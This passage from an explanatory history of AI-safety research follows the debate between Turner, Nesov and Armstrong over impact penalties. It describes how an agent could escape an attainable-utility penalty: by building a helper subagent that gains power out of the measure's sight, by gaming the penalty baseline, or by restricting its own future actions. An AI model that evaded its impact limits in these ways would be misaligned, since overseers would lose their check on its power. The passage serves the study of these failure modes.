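Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2018 discussion, doubted that intent verification could work in general. He imagined an AI that, with almost no effort, releases a second agent onto the internet. The second agent quietly takes over the universe while making sure the impact measure never registers a change. It uses resources that would otherwise go to waste, and if it hinders anyone, it helps them by exactly as much.

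Turner answered that intent verification would forbid this, since an agent that only wanted to achieve its goal wouldn't tell its helper to avoid helping too much. Nesov replied that the same plan could equally be described as doing nothing plus one slightly helpful thing, and he saw no essential difference between the two descriptions that a check could detect. Turner admitted it was an open question whether every plan breaks down into small enough actions, but he still expected some version to work.

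Nesov then described a helper that keeps its impact low without being told to. It wants only to achieve the goal, but it realises that the first agent can't create it unless its impact stays low. Turner called this a "really interesting point". He tentatively answered that building allies is useful for nearly every goal, so it would carry some penalty, and that the agent might do better to finish the job itself.

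### Helpers that the penalty doesn't cover

Before he thought of attainable utility, Turner faced a dilemma about other agents. A penalty that includes what others do encourages the agent to interfere with them, while one that leaves it out gives the agent a reason to have others cause the impact instead. Turner believed his measure avoided this dilemma because it doesn't depend on who is to blame, and he wrote that creating a high-impact successor is "basically just as impactful" as being one.

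In early 2020, Armstrong gave a counterexample in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Any robot that enters an alcove along the wall gains the power to teleport anywhere. The penalty's one auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting.

The robot starts two moves from an alcove. If the red button is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9, the robot's attainable utility is 0.9³, or about 0.73, because it needs two moves and a teleport. One step towards the alcove would raise this to 0.81, so the robot would incur a penalty. So far the penalty works as intended, because with a heavy enough penalty weight the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove, and never gains the power to teleport.

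But the robot can build a helper from parts lying nearby. While it builds, it stays two moves from the alcove, so its own attainable utility doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. Meanwhile, the helper walks into the alcove and teleports to the blue button.

The helper can even have the same objective as the first robot, including the penalty. That penalty depends on what the first robot could achieve, so it hardly restrains the helper.

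A reader asked why the first robot would earn anything when another robot pressed the button. Armstrong confirmed that the reward was for any robot pressing it, and added that if the first robot had to be there in person, the helper could carry it. The argument therefore applies to any goal that someone else can achieve for the agent, which includes most useful goals.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong extended the argument to measures that look further ahead, which don't necessarily fix the problem. If the measure's forecast assumes that the first robot will behave in a certain way, the helper can protect that robot's prospects while it behaves that way, and do as it pleases once the first robot stops. The trick fails if the forecast matches what the first robot does, because the first robot then never departs from the forecast, which is the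 helper's signal to stop holding back.

The original inaction baseline holds up better, because a helper doesn't let the robot escape a penalty for losing ability. But a helper does weaken a penalty for gaining ability. The first robot would be penalized just for being near enough to the red button to press it, while the helper can walk past the button as long as it doesn't press it. In Armstrong's terms, a restriction on having the power to do something becomes a restriction on doing it.

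To get this freedom, the first robot has to give up control of the helper. If it could shout "go south!" and the helper obeyed, the helper's position would count towards the first robot's ability to reach the red button. Armstrong's general point also applies to a robot acting alone. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its future actions. A robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

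Armstrong granted that many auxiliary goals make the trick harder, because the agent has to keep many quantities steady at once. But a powerful agent would also have many more actions to choose from, and it only needs a smaller penalty than it would incur by acting itself.

Turner accepted the argument, calling it "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He saw it as a flaw in how the formula measures power, which ought to be easier to fix than the problem of specifying values. His own-goal formula was meant to fix flaws of this kind, but it doesn't seem to fix this one. The robot in the corridor could already press the blue button in three turns by teleporting, so building a helper that needs at least three turns doesn't improve its prospects, and the formula doesn't penalize it.

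Intent verification might stop the robot from building the helper, for the same reason. Building it brings the robot no closer to reaching the blue button than waiting would, at least if the check ignores the penalty when calculating what the robot could achieve. But the check would also block the safe plan, the careful zigzag. The robot is always three turns from success by teleporting, so for most of the corridor zigzagging brings it no closer to success either.

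### Turner withdraws his list

Turner had already lost confidence in his list of requirements when Armstrong published these arguments. In 2019 he wrote that the list should no longer be researchers' "guiding star", though he thought Shah's three criteria of objectivity, safety and usefulness were about right. He had come to think that people who argued about the requirements probably wanted impact measures for different purposes.

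Turner proposed looking directly at how people get an agent to do what they want, which is to give it a goal and correct the goal when the results are wrong. The agent can ruin this process by changing the world so much that what people want becomes far harder to achieve, even for an agent with the right goal. It can also gain so much power that people can't correct it. Turner suggested judging designs by whether they naturally prevent both failures.

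In July 2020 he added a note to the original list saying that he no longer endorsed it as a way of grading impact measures. In it, he refers readers to *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a sequence of posts begun a year earlier, of which only the last part is about penalties. The sequence starts by asking why some events seem like a big deal to people, and answers that these events change someone's ability to get what they want, which is the idea behind attainable utility.

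The sequence has no checklist, so "goal-agnostic" is no longer a formal requirement, but Turner keeps half of the idea. In his illustrations, he adds the same condition to commands such as making paperclips or painting a car pink: the agent must not gain power. A designer could add this condition to any goal. Turner's reason for choosing it also applies broadly, because his catastrophic convergence conjecture is about badly chosen goals in general. The condition protects less against harms that need little power, such as the ones that worried Wei Dai.

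The requirement also called for a principled and continuous trade-off. The sequence's discussion of the penalty's weight instead considers whether an agent will find a reasonable plan before a catastrophic one as the designer relaxes the penalty. By that standard, the trade-off can change abruptly, as long as the reasonable plan comes first. Whether it does still depends on the goal, as the example of the agent with a target of a million paperclips showed.
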